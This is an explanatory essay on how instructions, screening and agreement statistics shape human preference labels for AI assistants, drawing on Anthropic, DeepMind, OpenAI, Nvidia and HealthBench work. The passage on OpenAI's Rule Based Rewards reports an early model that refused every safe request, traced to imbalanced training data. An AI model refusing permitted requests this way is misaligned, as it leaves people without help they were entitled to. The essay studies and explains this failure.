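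Raters judged harmlessness in a separate task, where they tried to make the assistant behave badly and then chose the *more harmful* response. Anyone training an assistant on this data therefore has to reverse the labels first. Separating the tasks spared raters most of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, although the helpfulness instructions also said that the assistant should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests.

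Raters in the harmlessness task chose the more harmful response, and each conversation continued from the response they chose, so the conversations became steadily worse. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that other teams have raters choose the more beneficial response instead.

Raters were told to click near the middle of the scale when two responses were equally good or both had serious problems. Anthropic then left the weakest preferences out of its datasets and gave all the others equal weight. If a rater felt torn between the headache answers and clicked in the middle, her judgement wasn't used to train the reward model, so the data would overstate how clear such choices are.

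### One rule at a time in Sparrow

In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind divided the goals of helpful, correct and harmless dialogue into 23 much narrower rules for Sparrow. One rule forbids threatening statements, and another forbids claims to have feelings or religious beliefs. The researchers avoided umbrella terms such as "toxicity", which earlier work had found ambiguous. They kept each rule short and understandable without the others.

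They did so because raters worked with only one rule at a time. A rater tried to lead Sparrow into breaking the rule, then marked whether it had. She didn't have to weigh the rule against other goals, and it is clear which criterion her label concerns. But she was also judging whether her own attempt had succeeded, which might make her too ready to find a violation.

Glaese and colleagues used rules for only part of the rating. In a second task, raters read an unfinished dialogue and picked the best of several possible continuations. The word "best" is about as open to interpretation as "better". A model had written both sides of the dialogue, so these raters were observers, unlike Anthropic's. The researchers used the raters' choices to measure helpfulness.

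Before choosing, however, raters judged whether each option was plausible and, if Sparrow had quoted a web page, whether the quotation supported the answer. These questions directed their attention to accuracy, which was probably useful, but meant that their overall choice was no longer a first reaction. Raters could also indicate that all the options were of low quality, which an ordinary comparison can't record.

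The rule on financial advice shows how much a rule's effect depends on its exact wording. It forbids such advice but adds in brackets that general questions about investment are acceptable. A medical rule in the same form would forbid medical advice but allow general questions about health. Answer A recommends a breathing exercise and Answer B recommends an appointment this week, so a strict rater could say that both break the rule. The rule would then not distinguish between them, although Answer B is much safer. To fix this, DeepMind would need another exception for advice to see a doctor.

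Glaese and colleagues write that their rules are not comprehensive and would need substantial expansion before real-world use. Raters sometimes disagreed about whether a response broke a rule, partly because they lacked the knowledge to check a claim and partly because some requirements remained ambiguous.

### Scoring helpfulness without safety

Later projects asked for separate scores on the same answer. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for models that answer questions about images, with separate preference labels for helpfulness and safety. Its scoring scales appear in a prompt that seems to be written for an AI grader, not a person. The paper cites earlier work in which GPT-4o matched human annotators in accuracy and consistency.

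The prompt has the grader score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and repeats the instruction to ignore safety, ethics and any effort to discourage harmful behaviour. A detailed answer to a dangerous question can therefore get a high score, while a plain refusal gets 0. A second scale runs from −3 for extremely harmful answers, through 0 for a plain refusal, to 3 for answers that give thorough reasons against doing harm. The grader must explain each score and then say which answer is more helpful and which is safer, with no ties.

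This arrangement records a conflict that an overall label would hide. For example, Answer A to the headache question might score 3 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness. But the helpfulness guidance covers only clarity, completeness and whether the answer follows the user's instructions. It doesn't mention accuracy, and "misinformation" appears only in the harmlessness scale. "More helpful" therefore has a narrower meaning under this prompt than it did for OpenAI, and a team that pooled these labels with OpenAI's would be combining measures of different things.

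The scales also don't completely separate the two qualities. On the harmlessness scale, the higher scores require long, detailed reasoning, so Answer B's three sentences might get only 1 even though they contain the safer advice. It is also unclear what score a pancake recipe should get, because every positive score describes an effort to prevent harm. This matters little for a dataset about dangerous images, but it would be a problem for anyone using the scale on everyday questions.

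One published example suggests that ignoring safety is difficult in practice. A user asks how to get past the security measures shown in an image. One answer briefly names phishing and malware, and the other lists ways to improve security. In the explanation, the second answer is rated more helpful even though it "does not directly address the user's question". The second answer is longer and more detailed, and detail counts toward a higher score. But advice on protecting a computer does not help someone who asked how to break into one, so the rating is hard to reconcile with a score based on how well the answer solves the user's problem.

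### Rubrics for a single conversation

All these projects wrote general criteria and left raters to apply them to each case. A rubric can instead list what a good answer to one question should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers that Arora and colleagues published in 2025, uses this method. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which describes a similar Chinese test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians came from 60 countries.

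Each criterion describes something specific, such as a fact the answer should include or a warning it should give, and is worth positive or negative points. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) gives the range as −10 to +10. An AI grader, GPT-4.1, marks each criterion as met or not met, so nobody has to decide which answer is better overall. Physicians have already made most of the difficult judgements by choosing the criteria and the points.

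Here is an invented rubric of this kind for the headache question.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises a medical examination within days | +7 | Not met | Met |
| Names symptoms that need emergency care | +5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains common causes of headaches | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Shows sympathy for her fear | +4 | Met | Not met |
| Suggests something she can do tonight | +3 | Met | Not met |
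| Promises that nothing is wrong | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Total | | 3 | 12 |

Answer B wins by a wide margin, but the result depends on how finely the physician divides the criteria. Suppose she lists tension, poor sleep and lack of water separately at 4 points each, and the breathing exercise and the bedtime routine at 3 points each. Answer A then scores 14 and wins, although neither answer has changed. This can happen because the scoring is compensatory, so points for one quality can make up for failures in another.

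*ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to an answer that covers fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria for a case. Because the threshold is only a count, an answer could still pass while omitting the most important warning.

*GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench because people wrote and weighted its criteria without a transparent rationale for their priorities. *GAPS* presents a rival test, with rubrics generated automatically from medical guidelines, but the example above shows that the criticism has some merit. Guidelines would help to decide how soon someone with new morning headaches should see a doctor, though they are less likely to help decide how many points sympathy deserves.

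Rubrics also need a way to handle questions on which doctors disagree. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognize how urgently a person needs care, uses physicians' agreement to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones. For the ambiguous cases, it checks whether a model's answers reflect the doctors' uncertainty. If half the doctors would see the headache patient today and half within the week, a criterion that accepts only "within the week" ignores a real medical disagreement. The rubric could instead accept either answer, or leave out the specific timing and require only advice to see a doctor soon.

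### Rewriting "choose the better response"

Suppose a company has been asking its raters to choose the better response to the headache question, and now wants to know what the labels mean. If it wants judgements about the assistant's role, it could use a prescriptive instruction like this one:

> Apply the criteria below, even where you disagree with them. The assistant cannot examine the user, so first choose the answer that makes fewer claims that her message alone cannot support. If they are equal, choose the one that better tells her what care she needs and how soon. If they are still equal, choose the one that responds more kindly to her fear. If you find no difference, mark a tie. If you lack the medical knowledge to judge, skip the pair and say what you would need to know.

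This instruction specifies the rater's standpoint and the order of the criteria, and it distinguishes a tie from a case the rater can't judge. The rater should choose Answer B at the first step because Answer A includes a promise that nothing is wrong.

The instruction still doesn't specify how soon she needs care, so a rater needs either medical training or a reference table. It also doesn't specify how to count claims, so one rater may treat "tension causes most headaches" as unsupported while another accepts it as common knowledge. Under the strict order, an answer that makes no doubtful claims but never mentions a doctor would rank above one that gives excellent advice but slightly overstates how rare tumours are. A company could instead borrow OpenAI's approach and let a large advantage on one criterion outweigh a small fault on another, but each rater would then have to decide what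 "large" and "small" mean.

If the company wants to know what people would like to receive, it needs a descriptive instruction:

> Imagine you had sent this message. Which answer would you rather receive? We want your own view, and there is no correct choice. Choose "no preference" if you would be equally happy with either, and "can't say" if you cannot imagine being in this situation. Then tell us the main reason for your choice in a sentence.

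Ana can now choose Answer A without making a mistake. The instruction still leaves open what the rater should imagine. Ana could picture herself frightened at midnight or calmly reading the answer the next day. She also may not know that new morning headaches need an examination. The company could tell her this first, but then it would be measuring informed preferences instead of immediate reactions. It also has to decide how to record "no preference" and "can't say", since only the first is a tie.

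Raters following this instruction do not need to be balanced. Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that balanced outputs can come from several distinct perspectives interacting, without each person giving balanced feedback. A rater who strongly favours comfort is then useful, provided the group also includes people who favour bluntness. Under the prescriptive instruction, the company would want both kinds of rater to set these leanings aside.

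Neither set of labels can replace the other. If most raters choose Answer A under the descriptive instruction, the company learns that a reassuring answer is popular, and perhaps that Answer B needs a kinder opening, but not whether an assistant should promise a stranger that she is well.

### The cost of detailed instructions

Detailed instructions take time to write and to use. In a small study, *Let Guidelines Guide You*, Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024) timed two ways of labelling sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. Two people used the usual method, choosing labels themselves with 12 guidelines to consult. Two others only marked which guidelines applied, and the researchers then converted the marks into labels. A batch of 100 sentences took the first pair about 60 minutes on average and the second pair about 150.

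The extra time produced a record of the reasons. The pair who chose labels directly reported that, as the study went on, they relied less on the guidelines and more on their own criteria, and consulted the text mainly for difficult sentences. They may have learned the guidelines well enough to apply them from memory but, as Ruggeri and colleagues point out, there is no way to tell from their labels. Four participants are too few to establish how common this shift is. Still, the study suggests that a long document has limited value if raters stop opening it.

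A company could use the same method for the headache answers. A rater would mark statements such as "promises an outcome nobody could know" or "names symptoms that need emergency care" instead of choosing A or B. The company would then use a fixed rule to turn the marks into a choice, and could change the rule later without paying for new ratings. Ruggeri and colleagues' method requires that raters not know the rule, so they cannot pick a winner first and then mark statements to justify it.

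But no list of statements will cover everything. An Answer C could meet every positive criterion in the rubric above and make no false promise, but run to fourteen paragraphs and put the emergency symptoms in the last one. It would score 23 points against Answer B's 12. A frightened person might never reach the symptoms, and a rater making an overall choice would probably notice this problem. The rubric's author could add a criterion about length or order, but only after thinking of the problem or seeing an answer like C.

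Teams therefore have a reason to keep an overall question alongside the detailed ones, as DeepMind did. When a rater's overall choice differs from the answer she rated higher on the criteria, she may have followed her taste or noticed something the criteria left out. Giving her a box to explain her choice gives the team a better chance of telling which.

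## Whether instructions change what raters judge

A rater can read a careful definition of "helpful" and still choose the answer she likes. Researchers can find out how often this happens by giving similar groups different instructions for judging the same material. The clearest experiment of this kind used Twitter posts, not an assistant's answers.

### Three groups and 200 posts

Röttger and colleagues tested their distinction between descriptive and prescriptive instructions. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, randomly divided them into three groups of 20, and had everyone label the same 200 posts as hateful or not. They chose only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one, so disagreement was likely.

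One group answered the question about personal feeling and tried to ignore what other people might think. Another answered the question about the criteria for hate speech, with a link to detailed guidelines and a request to disregard personal feelings. A control group answered the same question with only a short definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group, or someone for belonging to one.

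| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The detailed guidelines clearly made a difference, and the control group gives us reason to credit them rather than the question. Its members were also asked about criteria rather than feelings and given a definition, yet they agreed no more than people who were reporting their feelings. The two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues conclude that raters with little guidance tend to apply their own views. Someone who buys a dataset therefore can't assume that raters applied a criterion just because the question named it.

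The control raters could have used their own views in two ways. Some may have ignored the definition, as Ana might when she picks the comforting headache answer. Others may have tried to apply it, as Ben would, and found that it didn't settle the case. *Hate Speech Criteria* (Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues, 2022) lists questions that such a definition leaves open, including whether attacks on a dominant group count and whether it matters who is speaking. It also gives the example "They should lock you up!", which is threatening but which the paper considers hate speech only if it refers to the target's group. Even a control rater who had memorized the definition would have had to decide whether men are a protected group.

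The control group's prompt also lacked the request to disregard personal feelings, which may explain some of the difference between 0.15 and 0.78. It probably explains little, since a rater who sets her feelings aside still needs to know what counts as abusive. The experiment also measured only whether raters agreed with each other, so twenty people who misread a guideline in the same way would score as well as twenty who understood it.

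Even detailed instructions have limits. Röttger and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which prompts aimed at racial bias in hate speech labels reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. Worked examples can also introduce problems. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Bhandari, 2023) describes research by Parmar and colleagues in which crowd workers reproduced recurring patterns from the instruction examples in the data, and models trained on that data failed to generalize beyond those patterns. If the better answer in every example for the headache task happened to be the shorter one, raters might learn to choose short answers.

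### Gaps in OpenAI's safety instructions

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe a similar problem at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. Some raters who ranked responses to messages about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Mu and colleagues give this as an example of how raters may have to rely on "personal biases" when instructions are underspecified.

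Like Ben, these raters may have been trying to judge helpfulness rather than choosing what they liked, but pictured a user in the United States. A sentence in the instructions about users in other countries might have corrected them. But Mu and colleagues mention the episode only as an example. They don't say how many raters made this choice, and they had no comparison group with fuller instructions.

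In their second example, the raters knew OpenAI's policies and had labelled similar prompts for months. The raters collected four responses to each prompt and scored them from 1 to 7. When the assistant should refuse a request, a perfect refusal got a 7, a wordy one got less, and a response with forbidden content got a 1. Yet the first model that OpenAI trained on this data refused every safe request in the evaluation.

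The team traced the problem to the choice of responses. The instructions told raters to collect diverse responses but didn't say how often to include a refusal for a safe prompt. Such a refusal would have received a low score, but only a third of the safe prompts had one. As a result, the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the reward model gave refusals of safe requests almost the same score as helpful answers. The team fixed this by replacing one response to each safe prompt with a refusal.

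Raters could have followed the criteria exactly in every score, even though an outsider who saw only the finished model might have concluded that they were overcautious. Instructions therefore have to cover which answers raters collect as well as how they judge them.

### Asking for facts or for a verdict

Teams often make instructions more precise by breaking a judgement into small factual questions and combining the answers by a fixed rule, as in the rubric for the headache question. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found that people who report the facts do not give the same result as people who decide whether a rule has been broken, contrary to what this method assumes.

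The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a policy on school meals, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or short texts and had 20 people judge every item in each of two conditions.

In one condition, people marked whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a person had marked any of the three features. In the other condition, people read the rule, decided whether the item broke it and then chose the features that justified their decision. Balagopalan and colleagues call the first condition "descriptive", meaning that it asks what an image or text contains, whereas Röttger and colleagues use the word for questions about the rater's own view.

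The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. For example, 12 of 20 people might call a medium-sized dog "large", while only 9 would say it broke a ban on large dogs.

People who see the rule also know what the judgement is for, which might explain the difference. To check this, the researchers told another group the purpose, such as assessing clothes for an office or school, but did not show them the rule. The difference remained. Whether people gave their verdict before or after considering the features also made no significant difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt because a false accusation can do harm, unlike a mistake about a dog's size. They did not test this interpretation.

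The researchers then trained models on each kind of label and compared their predictions with people's verdicts. Models trained on the factual labels found too many violations and were less accurate, by about as much as if 20% to 40% noise had been added to the labels or 50% to 95% of the data had been discarded. For forum comments, training a small language model on verdicts instead of factual labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the factual labels and using a larger model improved it by only 2.1%.

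This comparison favours the models trained on verdicts, because the researchers also used verdicts as the correct answers. That is reasonable if a developer wants to reproduce human judgement. But if a landlord wants to hear about every large dog, the lenient verdicts are errors. Similarly, a company that employs raters to extend its policy may prefer the stricter result from the factual questions.

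The evidence is weaker for text, which is closest to an assistant's answers. The two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the forum comments. The significance threshold can flag up to 5% of items by chance, so the 3.5% is not by itself evidence of a difference. The evidence for comments comes from the average over all 2,000 of them.

Suppose an assistant tells the woman with headaches that her symptoms are "very unlikely to be serious". A rater might mark this as a promise that nobody could make but, if asked, say that it doesn't break the company's rule against false reassurance. Applying a fixed rule to the rater's marks would then make the assistant more cautious than the rater thinks it should be. But when comparing two answers, the rater may be equally lenient towards both, and the choice would stay the same.

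### What raters believe about the system

Raters also learn from the instructions, or guess, what the labels are for and how capable the system is. These beliefs can affect their labels even if they understand the criteria perfectly.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road far from the edge. The short road is better for a perfect driver. But a rater who expects the car to make mistakes has good reason to choose the long one, even if the video of the cliff road shows no mistake.

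They tested the idea with videos from a driving simulator. Before rating anything, some participants watched a car drive well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched no video. All of them then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. Every clip showed legal driving. The instructions said their choices would help improve a self-driving car.

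People who had seen the crash chose the cautious drive more strongly than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If we picked one person from each of these groups at random, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious ratings. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

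The researchers started with 259 participants and analysed 46 in each group, using only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence. Beliefs about this particular car also may not have caused the effect, since a video of a crash could make anyone more cautious about driving in general. Dandekar and colleagues point out that people who saw the crash also described the car's skills less favourably. But those people had just watched it crash, so their descriptions do not rule out a general increase in caution.

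Other research suggests that people also respond to knowing they are training a system. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites studies by Treiman and colleagues in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to instil norms they thought the system should learn. In the headache example, a rater might think Answer A is acceptable for this user but choose B because she fears that choosing A would teach the assistant to reassure everyone. Her label would then record a prediction about training rather than her taste or her assessment of the two answers.

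A developer may want raters to consider what the assistant might learn from their choice. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs and artificial raters compared its routes. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 on average if the raters had assumed that error rate, and −8.45 if they had assumed perfect control. The researchers therefore recommend showing raters representative examples of the system's current behaviour. A team that wants raters to judge only the two answers should instead tell them to ignore what the assistant might learn.

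Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to control more directly how people choose. Their participants compared clips of a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching a goal. A person can judge the clips by the points earned so far or by the quality of the vehicle's decisions, and the two methods can lead to different choices. When the researchers trained people to use one method, their choices followed it closely. When the researchers changed only the wording of the question, choices moved in the intended direction, but the effect was significant for only some methods and settings.

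Wording alone had a weak effect here, as it did in Röttger's control group. Trained participants also stopped following one of the methods entirely when they had to apply it in a new domain, possibly because the task was too tiring. The game is also much simpler than judging an assistant, because the researchers could calculate the correct choice under each method, while nobody can calculate which headache answer is more helpful.

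### From Twitter posts to assistants' answers

A brief search for a 2025 or 2026 experiment that gave raters of the same assistant outputs different instructions found none. Several recent projects come close:

- *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) had trained raters judge conversations from Anthropic's data, some for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. Each task had its own 700 conversations, so a difference in labels could come from the conversations instead of the question.
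- *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) told six raters of coding answers to disregard correctness and judge which answer better served a described user. All six had the same instructions.
- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gave 16 raters a calibration exercise to align their reading of four criteria without imposing a single aesthetic preference. This is an attempt to separate criteria from taste, but without an uncalibrated group it cannot show whether the exercise worked.

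The strongest evidence therefore still comes from content moderation. There is good reason to expect similar results with assistants, because "helpful" is as open to interpretation as "hateful", and many raters of assistants have also been crowd workers with a short definition and a screen of text. In OpenAI's hotline example, raters filled a gap in the instructions with their own assumptions, as the control group apparently did.

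A moderator gives a yes or no answer about one short post and can look up whether a group is protected, whereas a rater of assistants compares two long answers on several criteria and has to work out what the user wanted. Khurana and colleagues argue that a clear definition can confine subjectivity to borderline cases, though they add that even courts struggle to apply hate speech law consistently. Borderline cases may be much more common when raters compare two competent answers. Raters of assistants might therefore reach much less than 94% agreement even if they follow their guidelines carefully.

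Other differences suggest that personal taste might matter less with assistants. People tend to feel more strongly about hate speech than about which of two spreadsheet formulas is correct. Röttger and colleagues also selected posts that people had already disagreed about, while an ordinary set of answers would include many pairs that are easy to judge. Companies can train their raters for months, which the researchers did not do with their Mechanical Turk workers.

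The control group's result probably also applies to questions such as the one about headaches, where the criterion is vague and people have their own ideas about what a frightened person needs. The large improvement from detailed guidelines is less certain to apply, because no one has shown that guidelines can settle what "helpful" means as thoroughly as they can settle what counts as hate speech.

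### An experiment on assistants' answers

A direct test would randomly assign raters to different instructions and have them all compare the same pairs of answers. In some pairs, the answer that suits a common taste should be the worse one by the criteria, as in the headache pair. In others, one answer should be better in every respect, to check that raters are paying attention. Five sets of instructions would distinguish between the main explanations.

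| Instructions | Choice on the headache pair by a rater who follows them |
|---|---|
| Choose the answer you would rather receive | Whichever she likes |
| Choose the more helpful answer | Depends on what she takes "helpful" to mean |
| Choose the more helpful answer and set your own views aside | Still depends on her reading, but not on her liking |
| Detailed guidelines that put medical safety before comfort | B |
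| Equally long guidelines that put comfort before medical safety | A |

The request to set personal views aside appears on its own in the third row, which avoids the flaw in Röttger's comparison. The last two rows provide the strongest test, because only people who follow the guidelines would choose B under one set and A under the other. Higher agreement alone would be weaker evidence, since long guidelines of any kind might increase it by making people more careful.

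The groups would need more than 20 people each. Suppose that 60% choose A when asked which they would rather receive, and 40% choose it under the safety guidelines. If the instructions had no effect, a difference at least that large on a single pair would arise by chance about one time in four with 20 people in each group, and less than one time in a hundred with 100.

All raters should also say which answers they would rather receive on a separate set of similar pairs. The researchers could then check whether people who like comforting answers still choose them more often under the safety guidelines. If they do, their taste is still affecting the labels. The researchers could also train a reward model on each group's labels and test each model on the labels of all five groups, so that no model has the advantage that Balagopalan's verdict models had.

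With 100 people in each group and 40 pairs per person, the main comparison would need 20,000 labels. Lambert gives a price of a dollar or more per label, so it would cost at least $20,000. If people like Ana still chose comforting responses under the safety guidelines, a company that wanted raters to apply its own criteria would have to train them more thoroughly or recruit different ones.

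## Selecting raters and measuring their agreement

Before a company recruits different raters, it has to decide what makes a good rater. Someone who nearly always agrees with the company's staff suits some purposes but not others. The company's selection test also affects what the labels mean, because the data excludes the judgments of people who fail it.

### Screening raters

OpenAI screened candidate raters for InstructGPT in four ways, which Ouyang and colleagues describe in an appendix. Candidates flagged sensitive text, meaning anything likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several outputs for the same prompt. In both tasks, OpenAI measured how often the candidates' labels matched those of its researchers. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts that needed careful handling, and the researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates said for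 which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this because it wanted a team that could cover many groups but could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

The researchers set soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 out of 7 for writing. They made the final choice subjectively, so someone with 73% agreement and excellent writing might still have been hired.

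Suppose the ranking test included the headache question and the researchers preferred Answer B. Ana, who likes comforting answers, would lose marks for choosing A. If enough people like her fell below the cutoff, the dataset would contain fewer votes for comforting answers, even if the instructions never mentioned comfort. This suits a company that wants raters to apply its designers' judgement, but the company could not then cite the labels as evidence that people prefer blunt medical advice.

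Luck also affects who passes. On a test of 50 comparisons, a candidate who would agree with the researchers 70% of the time in the long run has about a one in five chance of reaching 75%. A candidate who would agree 80% of the time has about the same chance of scoring below 75%.

Anthropic spot-checked raters' writing rather than filtering them by agreement. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the assistant would also be better judges of its responses. They focused on the roughly 20 workers who had produced about 80% of the data, and banned a few whose work was very poor. A later comparison of labels showed that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

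Ana could easily pass this screen. But a writing test can favour certain tastes too, since fluent writers may care more about polished prose. Twenty people is also a small group if Anthropic wanted the wisdom of the crowd.

Other projects screen raters for expertise. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons from the chip company Nvidia. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed software engineering experience, and raters of other languages had to be fluent in them. These raters can catch errors that others would miss, but they also have professional tastes. The nurse who can't stand padding is qualified to judge whether the headache answers are safe, but his dislike of padding isn't medical knowledge.

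The company that supplies the raters can also affect the ratings. Nvidia's English-language raters came from Scale AI and mostly marked one response as clearly better. Its multilingual raters came from another firm, Translated, and gave more hedged marks. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to make stronger judgements, although the multilingual prompts may also have been easier, so the responses differed less.

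A representative sample of users has to include people like Ana, but a company can still remove raters who aren't reading, for instance those who choose a gibberish answer in a test pair. InstructGPT's raters were not a representative sample of users. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and three quarters were under 35.

Screening does not necessarily make raters more consistent. OpenAI also hired raters without a screening test, and they agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened raters. The groups may have rated different outputs, so we can't conclude that screening reduced agreement, but there is no sign that it helped. Removing unusual raters afterwards may not help much either. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* excluded the votes of seven physicians whose grading was statistically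 unusual, and the share of cases with disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points.

### Calculating agreement

The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. With more than two raters, researchers usually average over all pairs. If three raters split two to one on an item, for example, one of the three pairs agrees, so agreement on that item is 33%.

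Percent agreement doesn't take luck into account. Two people who toss coins to choose between A and B will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find p_e, we assume each rater uses each label as often as she actually did, but without looking at the answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

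Suppose two raters judge 200 pairs and agree on 146 of them, or 73%. Their kappa depends on how often they choose each side.

| | Both raters choose A half the time | Both raters choose A 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where both chose A | 73 | 133 |
| Pairs where both chose B | 73 | 13 |
| Pairs where they disagreed | 54 | 54 |
| Observed agreement | 73% | 73% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 68% |
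| Kappa | 0.46 | 0.16 |

In the right-hand column, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is 0.05 / 0.32, or 0.16. Each rater chose B for 40 pairs, but both chose B for only 13. They agreed mostly because both chose A very often.

If a team randomizes which answer appears first, raters will normally choose A about as often as B. Ratings on yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains a threat, are often much more lopsided. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* includes a lopsided case in which three AI models classified rubric criteria as factual, procedural or normative. They agreed 80% of the time, but chance alone would have produced 65% agreement, so Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only about 0.43.

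Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally serious. Weighted kappa is for graded marks and gives a larger penalty to marks that are further apart. The usual version squares the distance:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the raters) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

Weighted kappa can measure disagreement by the squared gap between marks. On a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", this gap is 1 for neighbouring marks and 16 for the two extremes. Suppose two raters always pick the same winner, but one always marks it "much better" and the other "slightly better". A wins half the time. The raters never give the same mark, so their ordinary kappa is 0. The squared gap between their marks is always 1, whereas by chance it would be 1 half the time and 9 the other half, an average of 5, so their weighted kappa is 0.8. If the developer then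 reduces the marks to a choice of A or B, as is common before training, the raters agree perfectly and kappa is 1.

Weighted kappa can also hide the disagreements that matter most for training. It penalizes a split between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better" the same as one between "A much better" and a tie, because both are two steps apart on the scale. But only in the first case do the raters pick different winners.

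Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels and with various kinds of scale. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. When two raters use A and B in the same proportions on many items, alpha is almost identical to Cohen's kappa. By a common convention, researchers need an alpha of about 0.67 to draw even tentative conclusions.

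In *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024), five researchers labelled the human values expressed in 200 items from Anthropic's dataset, with an agreement score of 0.85. They had first discussed the categories at length and shared a codebook. This shows that people can learn to apply the same categories to this material, but the researchers were not judging which responses were better.

### Published figures

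Three further sources allow comparison between projects. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe an earlier Nvidia dataset, in which about 1,000 raters scored individual responses. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, analysed all of that project's labels, including those Nvidia left out of the release, as well as MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four raters per pair. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compares separate questions about helpfulness and safety with a single overall question.

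| Source and raters | Question | Scale | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened raters | Which outputs are better overall? | Ranking, with ties allowed | 72.6% agreement |
| Ouyang and colleagues, unscreened raters | Same | Same | 77.3% agreement |
| Bai and colleagues, researchers against crowdworkers | Which response is more helpful and honest, or in a separate task more harmful? | Choice of two | About 63% agreement |
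| *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers | Which response is more helpful? Which is safer? Which is better overall? | Comparison of responses | 69.0%, 66.5% and 61.7% agreement |
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Which response do you prefer? | Five steps, including a tie | Weighted kappa 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 with all labels kept | How helpful is each response? | Difference between two scores from 1 to 5 | Weighted kappa 0.389 |
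| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 after filtering | How helpful is this response? | Five points | Weighted kappa 0.791 |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer3-Preference after filtering | Which response is better? | Six steps, with no tie | Weighted kappa 0.890 |
| *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, physicians | Does the answer meet this criterion? | Met or not met | Physicians unanimous in 77.5% of cases |

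The table does not rank the datasets by quality, because its figures are not directly comparable. Percentages and kappas are on different scales. Anthropic's 63% also measures agreement between researchers and raters, while OpenAI's figures measure agreement among raters.

The highest kappas also come from heavily filtered data. In HelpSteer2, weighted kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the team clarified its guidelines, kept only the three closest labels out of up to five, and removed raters who often disagreed with others. Because the team made these changes together, we can't tell how much the clearer guidelines contributed. Kappa reached 0.791 after the team removed samples on which raters still differed by more than two points, by which time it had discarded about half of all the labels. HelpSteer3-Preference used similar filtering, which Wang and colleagues give as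 one reason for its high kappa.

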